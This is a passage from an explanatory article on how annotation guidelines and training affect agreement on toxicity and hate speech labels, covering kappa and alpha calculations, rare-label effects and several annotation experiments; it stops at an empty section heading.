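# How annotation guidelines affect the reliability of toxicity labels, and whether guided and unguided labels measure the same thing

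## What are guided and unguided toxicity labels, and how is their reliability measured?

Toxicity labels are judgements about whether a piece of online text is rude, abusive or hateful. Researchers and companies collect them by asking people, known as annotators, to judge each post, often with a yes or no. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) uses toxicity as an umbrella term for hate speech, cyberbullying, misogyny, obscenity and more, and defines it as language so rude or unreasonable that it might well make someone leave a discussion. Hate speech is the narrower category of abuse aimed at a group, or at a person for belonging to it. Annotators often disagree about both, and a common remedy is to give them written instructions. A label is guided if the annotator had a definition or guidelines to apply, and unguided if the annotator had neither and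 relied on personal judgement.

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) includes a borderline example, "the refugees will live off our money". One reader may see a complaint about public spending that generalises and may be unfair, but contains no insult or threat. Another may see a whole group of people described as parasites. Both understand the sentence, but they disagree about how much hostility a post needs before it counts as hate speech, and perhaps about whether to judge the words or the attitude behind them.

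People who build automatic toxicity detectors have the most obvious need for such labels, because they use labelled examples to train classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. If the refugee sentence carries one label and a near-identical sentence carries the other, the classifier has nothing consistent to learn, and its score on a test with similarly inconsistent labels is hard to interpret. The damage depends on the kind of disagreement. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) describes simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which classifiers could tolerate very noisy labels if the disagreements had no pattern, but had trouble learning from much cleaner labels if the disagreements were patterned. Disagreement about toxicity does follow patterns. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and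 colleagues, 2021) cites findings that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people are more likely to call a random comment toxic.

Other researchers use the labels directly as evidence. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) relies on human labels of tweets (hate, offensive or neutral) to examine what a platform removes, and such an audit is only as reliable as its labels. The same problem arises in evaluating AI systems when the annotators are machines. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) treats language models as annotators of other models' answers and measures their agreement using the statistics that researchers apply to human annotators.

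### Levels of guidance

Guidance varies in degree, as three prompts from an experiment by Röttger and colleagues show. The researchers asked one group of annotators "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and told them to set aside what other people might think. A second group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using a short definition, which required the post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members for being part of that group. A third group answered the same question with a link to detailed guidelines and a request to disregard their own feelings. Because the prompts differ in the attitude they ask for as well as in the amount of instruction, it is harder to tell which of the two causes any difference in the labels.

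A short definition leaves many questions open. The two readers disagree about whether the refugee sentence is "abusive", and the definition does not settle whether refugees are a protected group, because it gives women as an example but no full list. Detailed guidelines are meant to settle such questions in advance, with criteria, examples and rules for borderline cases. They might state that calling a whole group a burden counts as hate speech, or that it does not. Either rule would bring the two readers into agreement. Such guidelines can be very long. Röttger and colleagues, for example, mention a 300-page set for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021.

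Few people can apply a document like that after one reading, so the fourth level adds training, in which annotators practise on sample posts and get corrections. Training makes agreement harder to measure. Krippendorff, whose work on reliability much of this field follows, holds that annotators should work independently, from instructions fixed in advance. Artstein and Poesio point out that projects often break these conditions by letting annotators discuss hard cases or by employing long-term collaborators who already know the purpose of the research. These annotators may agree for reasons that aren't in the written guidelines, so a new team using the same document might not reproduce their labels.

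The choice of level depends on the purpose of the labels, and Röttger and colleagues coined terms for two purposes. Descriptive annotation is meant to record annotators' own differing beliefs, much as a survey does, so a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs this kind. Prescriptive annotation is meant to have every annotator apply the one belief written in the project's guidelines. A social media company needs it to train a classifier that enforces the company's own content policy.

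These terms describe a project's aim, whereas "guided" and "unguided" describe the instructions its annotators received. The aim and the instructions do not always match. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a 2016 dataset by Talat and Hovy, who supplied 11 detailed criteria for hate speech. One criterion was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, which left annotators to decide what counted as problematic. The resulting labels are guided, but they probably do not encode a single belief.

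### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of posts to which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, researchers average this percentage over all pairs. But some agreement happens by chance. Two people who choose between two labels by tossing a coin will match on about half the posts, and two who label almost every post non-toxic will match on almost all of them, even without reading them.

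Chance-corrected measures remove this share. The usual form is:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the percentage agreement that chance alone would produce. The numerator is the amount by which the annotators' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means the annotators agreed less often than chance would predict.

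The common measures differ mainly in how they calculate the agreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Two annotators, Meg and Owen, each label ten items yes or no, and they agree on six. Meg says yes twice and Owen four times.

- **Cohen's kappa**, for two annotators, uses each person's own habits. The chance that both say yes is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the chance that both say no is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so expected agreement is 0.56. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.56) / 0.44, or about 0.09.
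- **Fleiss' kappa**, for any number of annotators, pools everyone's labels. Six of the 20 labels are yes, or 30%, so expected agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and kappa is about 0.05.
- **Krippendorff's alpha** also pools the labels but counts disagreement: alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn from the 20, without putting the first one back, will differ. That is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.40 / 0.442 = 0.095.

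Six matches out of ten sounds like middling agreement, and all three measures put it close to nothing.

The gap between the two kappas is small in this example, but researchers have long argued about it. Owen says yes twice as often as Meg, and a steady difference like this lowers Cohen's estimate of chance agreement, which raises the score. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that a systematic difference between annotators is itself evidence of unreliability, so it should not raise a reliability score. The objection applies to toxicity, where some annotators are simply stricter than others. Artstein and Poesio agree that a pooled measure is better for assessing reproducibility, but they show that the gap between the kappas shrinks as the number of annotators grows and seldom matters much in practice. They also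 show that for plain categories alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, apart from a correction for small samples. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), an otherwise useful guide to choosing among these measures, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators, but Meg and Owen's labels show that this is not quite right.

Alpha can also handle missing labels, which are normal when each annotator sees only some of the posts, and it can give partial credit for near misses on a rating scale. In a worked example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha for the same ratings was 0.76 when neighbouring points counted as near misses and 0.48 when every mismatch counted in full. An alpha from a study with a rating scale is therefore hard to compare with one from a study with yes-or-no labels. The 0.76 is also an imprecise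 estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81.

### What happens when toxic posts are rare

Toxic posts are a small minority of what people write. Garg and colleagues cite an estimate that harmful content makes up no more than 3% of tweets. Their rarity has a large effect on kappa. Suppose two annotators label two sets of 1,000 posts. Each annotator calls 30 posts toxic in the first set and 500 in the second, and they disagree on 40 posts in each set.

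| | Toxic label rare | Labels balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both say toxic | 10 | 480 |
| Only the first says toxic | 20 | 20 |
| Only the second says toxic | 20 | 20 |
| Both say non-toxic | 950 | 480 |
| Observed agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Expected agreement | 94.2% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.92 |

In the rare case, each annotator labels 3% of items toxic and 97% non-toxic, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.03² + 0.97² = 0.9418. With observed agreement of 0.96, kappa is (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.31.

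Statisticians sometimes call this the kappa paradox, and some regard the low score as a flaw in the measure, but Artstein and Poesio argue that it is justified. They show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the share of posts called toxic by one annotator that the other also called toxic, which here is 10 out of 30. Two annotators who marked every post non-toxic would agree 100% of the time, so 96% raw agreement is weak evidence that these two can tell toxic posts from the rest.

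When one label is rare, alpha can be much lower than the percentage agreement. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), for example, two annotators judged whether AI-generated images of animal-like characters were hateful. They agreed on 96.0% of the images, but alpha was 0.562. These figures imply that only about 5% of the labels were in the rarer category. The annotators often disagreed about ambiguous cues, such as a choice of colours, but rarely about explicit props, such as a noose.

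*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which pairs of annotators checked the output of an automatic system that tracks AI harms through social media comments. Almost all the output was correct, and on some subsets one annotator marked every item correct. Kappa on those subsets was exactly 0.000 because, when one person always gives the same answer, the observed agreement and the expected agreement both equal the share of items to which the other person gives that answer. A zero of this kind means that the sample varied too little to test the annotators, so it is not evidence that they were careless.

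*Move Fast and Mend Things* therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa, but its estimate of chance agreement falls as one label gets rarer. On the invented rare-label data, AC1 would be about 0.96. This fairly describes how often the annotators agreed overall, but it doesn't show that they disagreed on 40 of the 50 posts that at least one of them called toxic. The rare label is usually the one that matters for hate speech, so AC1 is a poor substitute for kappa, though it is reasonable to report both.

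Kappa is also hard to compare between datasets. Many projects search for hateful posts because a random sample contains so few, and a larger share of toxic posts tends to raise kappa even if the annotators are no more careful. The safest way to test a set of guidelines is therefore to have guided and unguided annotators label the same posts.

### How much agreement is enough?

Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or about 0.67 where tentative conclusions are acceptable. These thresholds are conventions from content analysis, a branch of social science in which researchers draw conclusions directly from labelled texts. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff first proposed the lower figure with great caution and later described even 0.80 as "a pretty low standard". In medical statistics, Landis and Koch proposed a far more lenient convention, describing values from 0.41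 to 0.60 as "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial".

Reliability scores for toxicity labels seldom come near 0.80. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) report that judgements of toxicity in online discussions usually score between 0.2 and 0.4, and they call fixed thresholds unreasonable for subjective work by large, varied pools of annotators. They argue that such thresholds suit an older setting, in which two graduate students followed detailed guidelines on a sample with balanced labels. Crowd workers differ more in culture and training, the questions are more ambiguous, and the label of interest is often rare. Each of these can lower the score even when the annotators do their job well. Wong and colleagues recommend that researchers instead repeat the labelling and compare the two rounds.

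Recent papers have mostly interpreted agreement scores leniently. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 and calls it moderate. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), whose annotators decided which claims in hateful posts deserve a fact-check, reports alphas of 0.54 and 0.57 and describes agreement as moderate to substantial. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people judge which text they prefer, treats an alpha of 0.25 as normal for a subjective task.

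Wong and colleagues are right that a cutoff cannot distinguish careless annotators from a question on which careful people differ. But a score is not good just because it is normal for the field. An alpha of 0.3 means that annotators disagreed 70% as often as they would have by chance, and a classifier trained on one annotator's labels would reproduce that person's opinions on many posts. Artstein and Poesio found that, in their own projects, only values above 0.8 accompanied labels of reasonable quality, but they doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose. They ask researchers to report how many annotators took part, whether they worked independently, and whether they relied only on the written manual.

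How to interpret a low score also depends on the project's aim. If the aim was prescriptive, an alpha of 0.2 indicates a fault in the guidelines or in how annotators applied them. Röttger and colleagues argue that if the aim was descriptive, agreement scores can at best indicate how subjective the task is, not how good the data is. Researchers also disagree about whether a project should aim for high agreement at all.

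### Reliability and validity

Kappa and alpha measure reliability. Hayes and Krippendorff understand this chiefly as reproducibility, meaning that other annotators with the same instructions would produce the same data, within a tolerable margin. Reliability is different from validity, which is whether the labels measure what the project set out to measure, such as hatefulness (researchers call this the construct).

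Suppose a project tells its annotators that a post is hate speech if it contains any word from a list of slurs. Agreement would be almost perfect, but the annotators would flag a post in which someone quotes a slur to complain about it, and they would miss a call to drive a minority out of town if it contained no listed slur. Their labels would measure the presence of listed words rather than hate speech. Reliability is still necessary, because labels that change with every new annotator cannot measure anything well, but even a perfect alpha does not prove that labels are valid.

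*Explain the Flag* (2026) had annotators relabel tweets from existing datasets in English, French and Greek. The French annotators agreed with one another most, with an alpha of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Greek and 0.54 for English. Yet the new labels generally agreed poorly with the original ones, and the French labels agreed least. The paper's explanation is that the original French dataset seems to use a narrower definition of hate speech. If so, neither set of French labels need be wrong, because the new annotators were consistently labelling a somewhat different construct. Their alpha could not have revealed this difference, which appeared only when their labels were compared with the original ones.

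To test whether written guidelines raise agreement, researchers must compare kappa or alpha within a guided group of annotators to the same statistic within an unguided group. Whether guidelines also change what the labels measure is a separate question, which requires comparing the two groups' labels post by post. Ross and colleagues studied both questions in an experiment with tweets from the 2016 refugee crisis. They took a strong correlation between guided and unguided labels as a sign that the two measure the same construct, and Garg and colleagues later repeated this interpretation.

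## Does a short definition make annotators agree more?

Ross and colleagues gave one group of people a short definition of hate speech and another group none, and found no consistent difference in how well each group's members agreed. The experiment was small, with 56 people and 20 tweets, but few others have made this comparison so directly. Later studies compared definitions with one another rather than with no definition, but their results help explain why this one had so little effect on agreement.

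### The experiment with refugee tweets

The tweets came from a collection the researchers built in early 2016, when they could find no German hate speech dataset about the refugee crisis. They searched Twitter for ten hashtags that people can use as insults, such as #Rapefugees and #AsylantenInvasion, and gathered 13,766 tweets. They removed replies, retweets, near-duplicates, tweets with pictures or links, and anything too hard to understand. After they also dropped one hashtag that brought in a lot of hatred on other subjects, 541 tweets remained.

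Six researchers split these tweets (469, according to the paper's introduction) into six parts of about 90, and a different pair labelled each part. Alpha was only 0.38, although all six researchers knew the published definitions of hate speech. They attributed the disagreement to ambiguity in those definitions and to differences in cultural background and personal sensitivity. They also suspected that the wording of the question mattered.

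For the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 56 people to one of two online surveys. In one survey, 25 people saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. Under the rule, users must not promote violence against people, or "directly attack or threaten" them, because of their race, religion, national origin or several other characteristics. The other 31 people saw no definition. Everyone saw 20 tweets in random order and answered three questions about each: whether it was hate speech, either by the definition or in their own opinion; whether Twitter should ban it; and how offensive it was, from 1 to 6.

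| | Definition shown | No definition | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 31 | |
| Tweets called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% | .26 |
| Tweets recommended for a ban | 32.6% | 17.6% | .01 |
| Mean offensiveness | 3.49 | 3.42 | .55 |

The definition did not consistently raise alpha, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions. If about a third of the answers to a yes-or-no question are yes, alphas in this range mean that two people gave the same answer 64% to 69% of the time, compared with 56% expected by chance.

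The p column shows how often a difference at least that large would occur by chance if the definition had no effect. The guided group called fewer tweets hate speech, but a gap that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The definition may still have affected the hate speech labels, since a rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 21 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The difference in recommended bans is much harder to attribute to chance.

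Ross and colleagues also calculated the share of each group that called each tweet hate speech. The groups' shares had a correlation of 0.895, so the researchers took both kinds of label to measure the same construct. The correlation can be this high even when alpha is very low, because averaging the answers of 25 or 31 people cancels out much of the disagreement between individuals.

### Did the definition change people's opinions?

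The guided group's answers to the hate speech question and the ban question differed in only 18 of 500 cases (3.6%). In the unguided group, the gap between 40.3% and 17.6% means that the two answers differed in at least 22.7% of cases. People were therefore far more likely to think that a tweet was hate speech but that Twitter should leave it up when they had not been given a definition.

Ross and colleagues inferred that the guided annotators had aligned their own opinions with the definition. These annotators were told to apply the definition when answering the hate speech question, but they could give their own view when answering the ban question. Their view of what Twitter should ban matched the definition almost perfectly, and they wanted more bans than the unguided group did, so the definition seems to have influenced what they thought.

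A simpler explanation is that the definition changed how people understood the question of whether Twitter should ban a tweet, perhaps without changing their opinions. The definition was a list of things that Twitter bans. Someone who has just decided that a tweet breaks Twitter's rule, and can still see the rule on the screen, has more or less answered the ban question. They might privately favour a more permissive rule and still say yes because they think a company should enforce the rules it has.

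People also like to answer consecutive questions consistently. This can't be the full explanation, because the unguided group answered the same questions in the same order and often gave different answers. But the wish to be consistent would have had a stronger effect when both questions seemed to be about the same rule.

The offensiveness ratings are weak evidence that reading Twitter's rule did not change people's own views. This question had the least to do with the rule, and the two groups' averages were almost the same, at 3.49 and 3.42. But a person can change their mind about bans without finding a tweet any more or less offensive. The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the rule, as small random groups tend to. Among those who reported their gender, 43.5% of the guided group were women, compared with 58.6% of the unguided group.

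A follow-up could separate the two explanations by using a definition unrelated to Twitter's rules, such as one from a dictionary. If people's answers about bans still matched their hate speech labels, that would strengthen the case for a real change of opinion. For now, the choice of definition probably explains most of the match.

### Comparing five definitions

Twitter's rule may simply have been a poor definition for the purpose. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, tried five others. They took posts from existing datasets and paid crowd workers in the United States to label them again. In each version of the task the workers had to decide whether a post was harmful, under one of these terms:

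- **Toxic:** rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave a discussion.
- **Abusive:** hurtful language, including hate speech, derogatory language and profanity.
- **Offensive:** containing unacceptable language (profanity) or a targeted offence, whether veiled or direct.
- **Hateful:** expressing hatred towards a group, or meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members.
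- **HOTA:** any of the above (the name stands for hateful, offensive, toxic, abusive).

The researchers prepared five batches of 200 posts, with 50 posts from each of four sources in every batch. The original labels marked half the posts as harmful. The workers saw the same examples whichever definition they had, so only the term and the definition varied. In each batch, 80 posts served as test questions, which workers had to answer correctly. This screening should, if anything, raise agreement.

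Every worker had a definition, so the study can show whether the choice of definition matters but not whether having one is better than having none. No definition clearly produced the highest agreement. Alpha was generally low and varied between sources and between repetitions. The two broadest terms, toxic and HOTA, gave the steadiest results, but their alphas stayed below 0.5. Korre and colleagues left open whether to trust a higher score that might not recur or accept a lower, more stable one. Some of the variation is probably noise, since each batch had only 50 posts from any one source.

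Matching the definition to the data did not help either. One source was a set of tweets that an earlier project had labelled for hate speech, and workers agreed more consistently on these when judging toxicity than when judging hate speech.

The posts that divided the workers most show the limits of a one-sentence definition. The definition of abusive language mentions profanity, yet workers who used it disagreed about posts that were plainly profane. This may be because "hurtful language, including profanity" could cover every swear word or only those meant to hurt. Under the toxicity definition, many of the hardest posts were ironic. In one, the writer, possibly a woman, sarcastically repeats the idea that her place is in the kitchen. Another post caused high disagreement under three of the five definitions, but it mixed Hindi and English, and no definition of harm can help a reader who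 doesn't understand the language.

The new labels also differed from the original ones. Korre and colleagues did not tabulate how many labels changed, but they trained detectors whose accuracy gives an indirect measure. For each source, they trained a copy of BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on posts with their original labels. They then compared its predictions on other posts with both the original and the new labels. The table shows each detector's accuracy on posts from its own source.

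| Source and original label | Original labels | Toxic | Hateful | Offensive | Abusive | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Tweets, offensiveness | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Facebook posts, aggression | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Wikipedia comments, toxicity | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

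The hate speech tweets in the top row are the clearest test, because the new annotators were given the definition of "hateful" from the project that first labelled those tweets. The detector's accuracy was 0.82 against the original labels and 0.64 against the new ones. If both scores are for the same posts, at least 18% of the labels must have changed, because relabelling one post can change the number of correct predictions by at most one. So the original definition was not enough to make new annotators reproduce the original labels.

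The Wikipedia comments are an exception, because the Wikipedia detector did better on the new toxicity labels than on the old ones. This suggests that the new workers labelled toxicity more predictably. The Facebook detector did no better than chance on some of the new labels. Four doctoral students, all native speakers of Hindi, had originally labelled the Facebook posts for open and covert aggression. The American crowd workers were given a different term, so they were probably judging something else and may have missed some of what was in the posts.

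These figures need some caution. Korre and colleagues write that they repeated each definition five times with different data, but they also describe the 1,000 posts as 200 per definition. If each definition had its own 200 posts, some of the differences in the figures would come from the posts rather than the definitions.

Across most of the table, the new labels under the two broad terms are the closest to the detectors' output. Korre (2025), who recounts the study in the doctoral thesis *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, warns against treating this as a clear advantage of broad definitions, because annotators and detectors may do well with broad terms only by missing finer distinctions.

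The thesis also tests definitions with legal force. Three people with legal or criminological training read the hate speech laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom and judged which of 100 hateful tweets could lead to prosecution under each. The work took each of them about ten hours. Their average kappa was 0.19 for the Greek law, 0.42 for the Italian and 0.43 for the British. The same people judged the same tweets under each law, so the wording of the law seems to affect agreement, but three annotators are too few to be sure how large the effect is.

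Even the two better scores are modest for experts who had studied the text closely. Much of the disagreement was about whether a tweet could incite violence. When a tweet called for deporting "them all" and building a wall, two of the experts saw no clear racial motive. The third considered the political climate and the reference to the US-Mexico border, and judged that the tweet could be prosecuted. Korre observes that the instructions left unclear whether to use such background knowledge.

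Agreement scores for other legal definitions can be higher. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 for people who labelled online comments using the definition in Malta's Criminal Code. But that pilot study had no unguided group, so we can't tell whether the definition improved agreement.

### An experiment on media bias

The largest controlled test of definitions looked at ratings of bias in news articles, not toxicity. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 people in the United States. Each person read six articles from a pool of 300 and rated them from 1 to 6 for four kinds of bias: linguistic, gender, political and context bias (slant through what an article leaves out or adds). The researchers wrote three definitions of each kind, based on different research traditions, and randomly assigned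 one to each person. They kept the article pool and the interface the same across definitions.

The three definitions of linguistic bias differed widely. One covered loaded word choice, as in "Police crushed a mob after midnight". Another covered grammar that hides who is responsible, as in "Disability benefits were cut by 8%". The third covered demeaning labels for people, such as "junkies". An article with many loaded verbs but no demeaning labels would be biased under the first definition but not the third.

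Ratings changed with the definition people were given. Average linguistic bias was 3.77 with the word-choice definition, 3.40 with the grammar definition and 2.97 with the labels definition. For gender bias, the average was 2.33 with a definition about who gets quoted as an expert and about 2.02 with the other two. The differences for political and context bias were only about 0.2 points. Except for context bias, definitions had the largest effects on articles with middling ratings. If toxicity works the same way, changing the definition will most affect the labels of posts like the refugee sentence, which were already hard to label.

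Each definition also came in two lengths. The short version had one or two sentences and one example, and the long version explained the same idea more fully with three examples. The long version raised ratings of linguistic bias from 3.24 to 3.50 and had no detectable effect on ratings of the other three kinds.

People who shared a definition still disagreed a good deal. Wessel and colleagues had several people rate some of the articles under the same definition, and alpha for these ratings was 0.39. It was slightly higher with long definitions (0.40) than with short ones (0.35). Alpha was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.11 to 0.18 for the other kinds of bias. These alphas are for a rating scale, so they are not directly comparable with those for yes-or-no labels.

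The participants also rated their confidence in each judgement. Confidence varied with the idea in the definition for all four kinds of bias, but not with the definition's length. More confident people gave more extreme ratings, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.45. Wessel and colleagues conclude that confidence reflects how firmly people commit to their own reading, and they warn against using it as a sign of reliability. Giving more weight to confident annotators might therefore just favour people who give extreme ratings.

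The experiment had no group without a definition, so it can't show whether any of these definitions improved agreement. Wessel and colleagues expect other subjective tasks to be similarly sensitive to definitions. The changed labels in the study of harmful language fit that expectation, but nobody has run an equally well-controlled experiment on toxicity.

### What a short definition can do

There is little evidence that a short definition makes individual annotators agree much more. Röttger and colleagues also found that annotators given a short definition agreed with each other no more than annotators giving personal opinions. A short definition can still change a group's average labels, especially if it changes what the group is looking for. It also tells later users of a dataset what the labels were supposed to mean, which they need to know before combining it with another dataset.

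The likely reason is that a short definition replaces one disputed term with several others. To apply Twitter's rule to "the refugees will live off our money", an annotator has to decide whether the sentence "directly attacks" people and whether it does so because of their national origin. Annotators who disagree about whether the sentence is hate speech can easily disagree about these questions too.

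The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 20 tweets and about 30 people, an alpha near 0.25 has a margin of error of very roughly ±0.14, so the refugee experiment could easily have missed a gain of 0.1. It would probably have detected a rise to 0.67, Krippendorff's lower threshold. The experiment also tested only one rule, on tweets from hashtags chosen for their hostility. A definition might help more with a wider mix of posts.

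Ross and colleagues concluded that annotators need more detailed instructions and planned a new set with clear-cut criteria. Their experiment gives a reason to try such instructions but did not test whether they work. Wessel and colleagues did not test this either, because they deliberately wrote their long definitions of media bias without rules for borderline cases.

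## Do detailed guidelines and training make annotators agree more?

Detailed guidelines can make annotators agree far more than a short definition does. In a randomised experiment by Röttger and colleagues, kappa was 0.78 among annotators with detailed guidelines and 0.20 among annotators giving personal opinions. Several larger projects that combined detailed guidelines with training still reported lower scores, between about 0.45 and 0.6. Part of the gap comes from differences in the posts and labels, which make the scores hard to compare. But agreement also seems to depend on things that are hard to convey in a document, such as how strict a team has become through working together.

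### An experiment with disputed tweets

The researchers randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20. Each group had ten men and ten women, because the researchers wanted disagreement within groups and assumed men and women would differ about what is hateful. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

The 200 tweets came from a collection that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017. The three original annotators had split two to one on every tweet, and the majority had labelled half of the tweets hateful.

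One group gave personal opinions, one applied a short definition and one applied detailed guidelines. The guidelines group's prompt also asked for "objective judgments".

| | Personal opinion | Short definition | Detailed guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 73.9% | 72.5% | 93.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Expected agreement | 67% | 68% | 71% |

The bottom row is calculated from the other two, because expected agreement equals (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa). For the guidelines group, this gives (0.937 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or 0.71. Expected agreement was slightly higher in the guidelines group than in the opinion group, so the chance correction made the gain look a little smaller. If the two groups had had the opinion group's expected agreement, the guidelines group's kappa would have been 0.81. More evenly balanced labels, which can raise kappa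 by themselves, therefore do not explain the gain.

Raw percentages also show more agreement in the guidelines group. On average, two people from the opinion group disagreed on about 26% of the tweets, and two people from the guidelines group disagreed on about 6%. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The opinion group and the short-definition group did not differ systematically in which tweets their members disagreed on, so Röttger and colleagues concluded that people given only a short definition tend to fall back on their own views.

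### What the comparison leaves open

The opinion group and the guidelines group also answered differently worded questions. The short-definition group's question had the same wording as the guidelines group's, yet its agreement was no higher than the opinion group's, which suggests that the wording alone doesn't explain the difference. However, only the guidelines group's prompt asked for objectivity. That request may have helped, though it seems unlikely to have made people so consistent without detailed criteria. A fourth group, given the short definition and asked to be objective, would have shown how much the request affected agreement.

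The choice of tweets also makes the size of the gain hard to generalise. Röttger and colleagues note that annotators can agree very well about clear-cut posts even with minimal guidelines, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of posts than on these disputed tweets. The disputed tweets may also have raised the same few questions repeatedly. If dozens of them depended on whether a slur used casually counts as hate, one rule could settle them all, and equally good guidelines would raise agreement less on more varied posts.

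The experiment tested only one set of guidelines, and there is little independent evidence. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) also reports higher agreement with criteria than without, but it used tweets from the same collection. Heineking (2024), in *Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction*, found a similar effect for warnings about abuse, but a single language model did all the annotating, answering as people with ten different demographic profiles.

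The researchers did not report how often the labels matched those of an expert on the guidelines, so high agreement does not show that annotators applied the guidelines correctly.

The original labels can't serve as that check, since they came from split votes under a different, briefer definition. The guidelines group's expected agreement of 71% implies that the less common answer made up only about 17% of its labels, whereas the original labels were evenly divided. At least a third of the group's labels must therefore differ from the originals. The opinion group's labels were almost as uneven, so the guidelines cannot be the whole reason for the change.

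### Trained annotators who agree less

Röttger later worked on *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, which took the same prescriptive approach on a far larger scale. Its 36 annotators were trained native speakers, with one team of three for each of eight languages and four countries. They labelled 540,000 tweets using a codebook based on Twitter's policy at the time, with decision rules and examples. The researchers hid four known examples of hate speech or other prohibited content in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and an annotator who missed them had to redo the batch.

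Despite all this, Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 overall. By language, it ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

The 0.50 mostly reflects how well annotators could tell offensive tweets from neutral ones. They chose between three labels (hate, offensive and neutral), but only 0.29% of randomly chosen tweets were hateful. The 0.50 therefore does not mean that the codebook worked less well than the guidelines in the experiment. When pairs of annotators sorted the hateful tweets into violent and non-violent, kappa was 0.65.

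The differences between teams are more informative, because every team used the same codebook. Kappa was 0.42 for the general English sample and 0.64 for the United States sample, so the difference must come from either the tweets or the annotators.

In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) also trained their annotators, who were Danish university students. The five who labelled English tweets worked with the researchers on the first 200 to improve the codebook and resolve disagreements. Their alpha for hatefulness was still only 0.46. Three other students labelled Danish tweets after similar training, and their alpha was 0.58.

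The codebook's wording may be part of the reason. It defined hateful elements as expressions of a motivation to degrade, harass or intimidate, so annotators had to infer a motive. In the paper's summary of the guiding principles, slurs are "often indicative of hate" and demeaning language is "typically" hateful. Annotators can learn what to look for from rules like these, but they must still decide whether each case is hateful, and even long guidelines can have this problem.

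Scores in this range are common. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.56 for toxicity after three rounds of annotator training, and lists 0.46, 0.51 and 0.64 for three earlier datasets.

Few projects report agreement after each round of training, but OLID-BR, a dataset of offensive comments in Brazilian Portuguese, does. Contract workers began annotating in the second round. Before the third, the dataset's creator retrained the annotators using the second round's results, replaced one and trained another individually. The fourth round used the same guidelines on more comments.

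| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, types of toxicity | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Alpha, offensive or not | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Unanimous answers, offensive or not | 73% | 65% | 58% |

Agreement about types of toxicity (insults, racism, sexism and so on) more than doubled after the retraining, and most of the gain lasted. A new annotator joined at the same time, which may explain some of the improvement. Agreement on the simpler question of whether a comment was offensive at all remained poor.

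In the bottom two rows, annotators gave unanimous answers less often with each round, yet alpha rose because the labels became more balanced. The figures imply that the more common answer made up about 89% of labels in the second round and 77% in the fourth, so chance alone would have produced less agreement in the fourth. Judged only by percentages, training would seem to have made the annotators worse.

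### Revising guidelines until agreement rises

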